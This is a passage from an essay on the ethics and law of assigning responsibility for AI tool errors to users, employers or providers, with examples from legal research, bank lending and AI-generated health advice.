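Shifting responsibility to the user is harder to justify for omissions. Suppose a lawyer's research tool finds nine relevant judgments but misses a tenth that would have won the case. Nothing in the output shows that a judgment is missing, and she could find out only by redoing the research by another method. A court could reasonably expect a second search in an important case but not for every minor question. If her firm bills clients for only one hour of research because it has bought the tool, the firm shares responsibility for what she had no time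 to find.

#### The employee under orders

The German bank's loan consultants did not choose the tool, could not override it and gained nothing from taking the blame for it. Almost none of the conditions hold, so blaming the consultants for a wrong refusal would be unfair. The AMA's proposal to hold organisations responsible when they require a product follows the same reasoning and would make sense outside medicine too. Employers usually already have to pay for their employees' mistakes at work, so such employees mainly lack protection against dismissal, discipline and damage to their reputations.

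Being ordered to use a tool doesn't excuse everything a user does. A consultant who notices that the tool has mixed up two customers and says nothing is partly to blame for the result, because she could have reported the error. The loan consultants were also responsible for the reasons they invented. Professionals are a harder case, because a doctor or lawyer has duties to patients or clients that an employer can't cancel. If a hospital orders an emergency doctor to act on a system she knows is unreliable, she may have a duty to refuse. How much she should risk for that duty is open to dispute, particularly if refusing would leave the patient with no reading of the scan.

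#### The consumer

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin asks a search engine whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. An AI summary wrongly says yes, though the combination can cause serious bleeding. She has no medical training and no insurance against bad advice, and she hardly accepts the risk freely by scrolling past a general warning. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that the public is poorly equipped to assess medical content, and argues that developers have to make it reliable before people see it. The Munich court's ruling against Google supports this view, though the claimants were publishers, not users. In the United States, it is unsettled whether the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post also covers AI answers.

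The provider has a better case for shifting responsibility to the user when the stakes are low. If an AI answer gives the wrong closing time for a shop, the user loses half an hour, and she could have checked the shop's own website. A specific warning also strengthens that case. If the summary had included the warning "ask a pharmacist first if you take blood thinners", the woman would have known what to do, and she would bear some responsibility for ignoring it.

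People disagree more about free medical answers that are usually right. Suppose a service seriously harms one person for every 1,000 it leads to treatment they need. If the provider has to pay for the harm but earns nothing from the benefit, it may stop answering medical questions, and people who can't afford a doctor would lose the most. Lawmakers could instead limit the provider's liability if it tests its answers and publishes the results, and compensate injured users from a fund paid for by a levy on such services. The provider would still have a reason to reduce errors if its levy rose with the number of successful claims.
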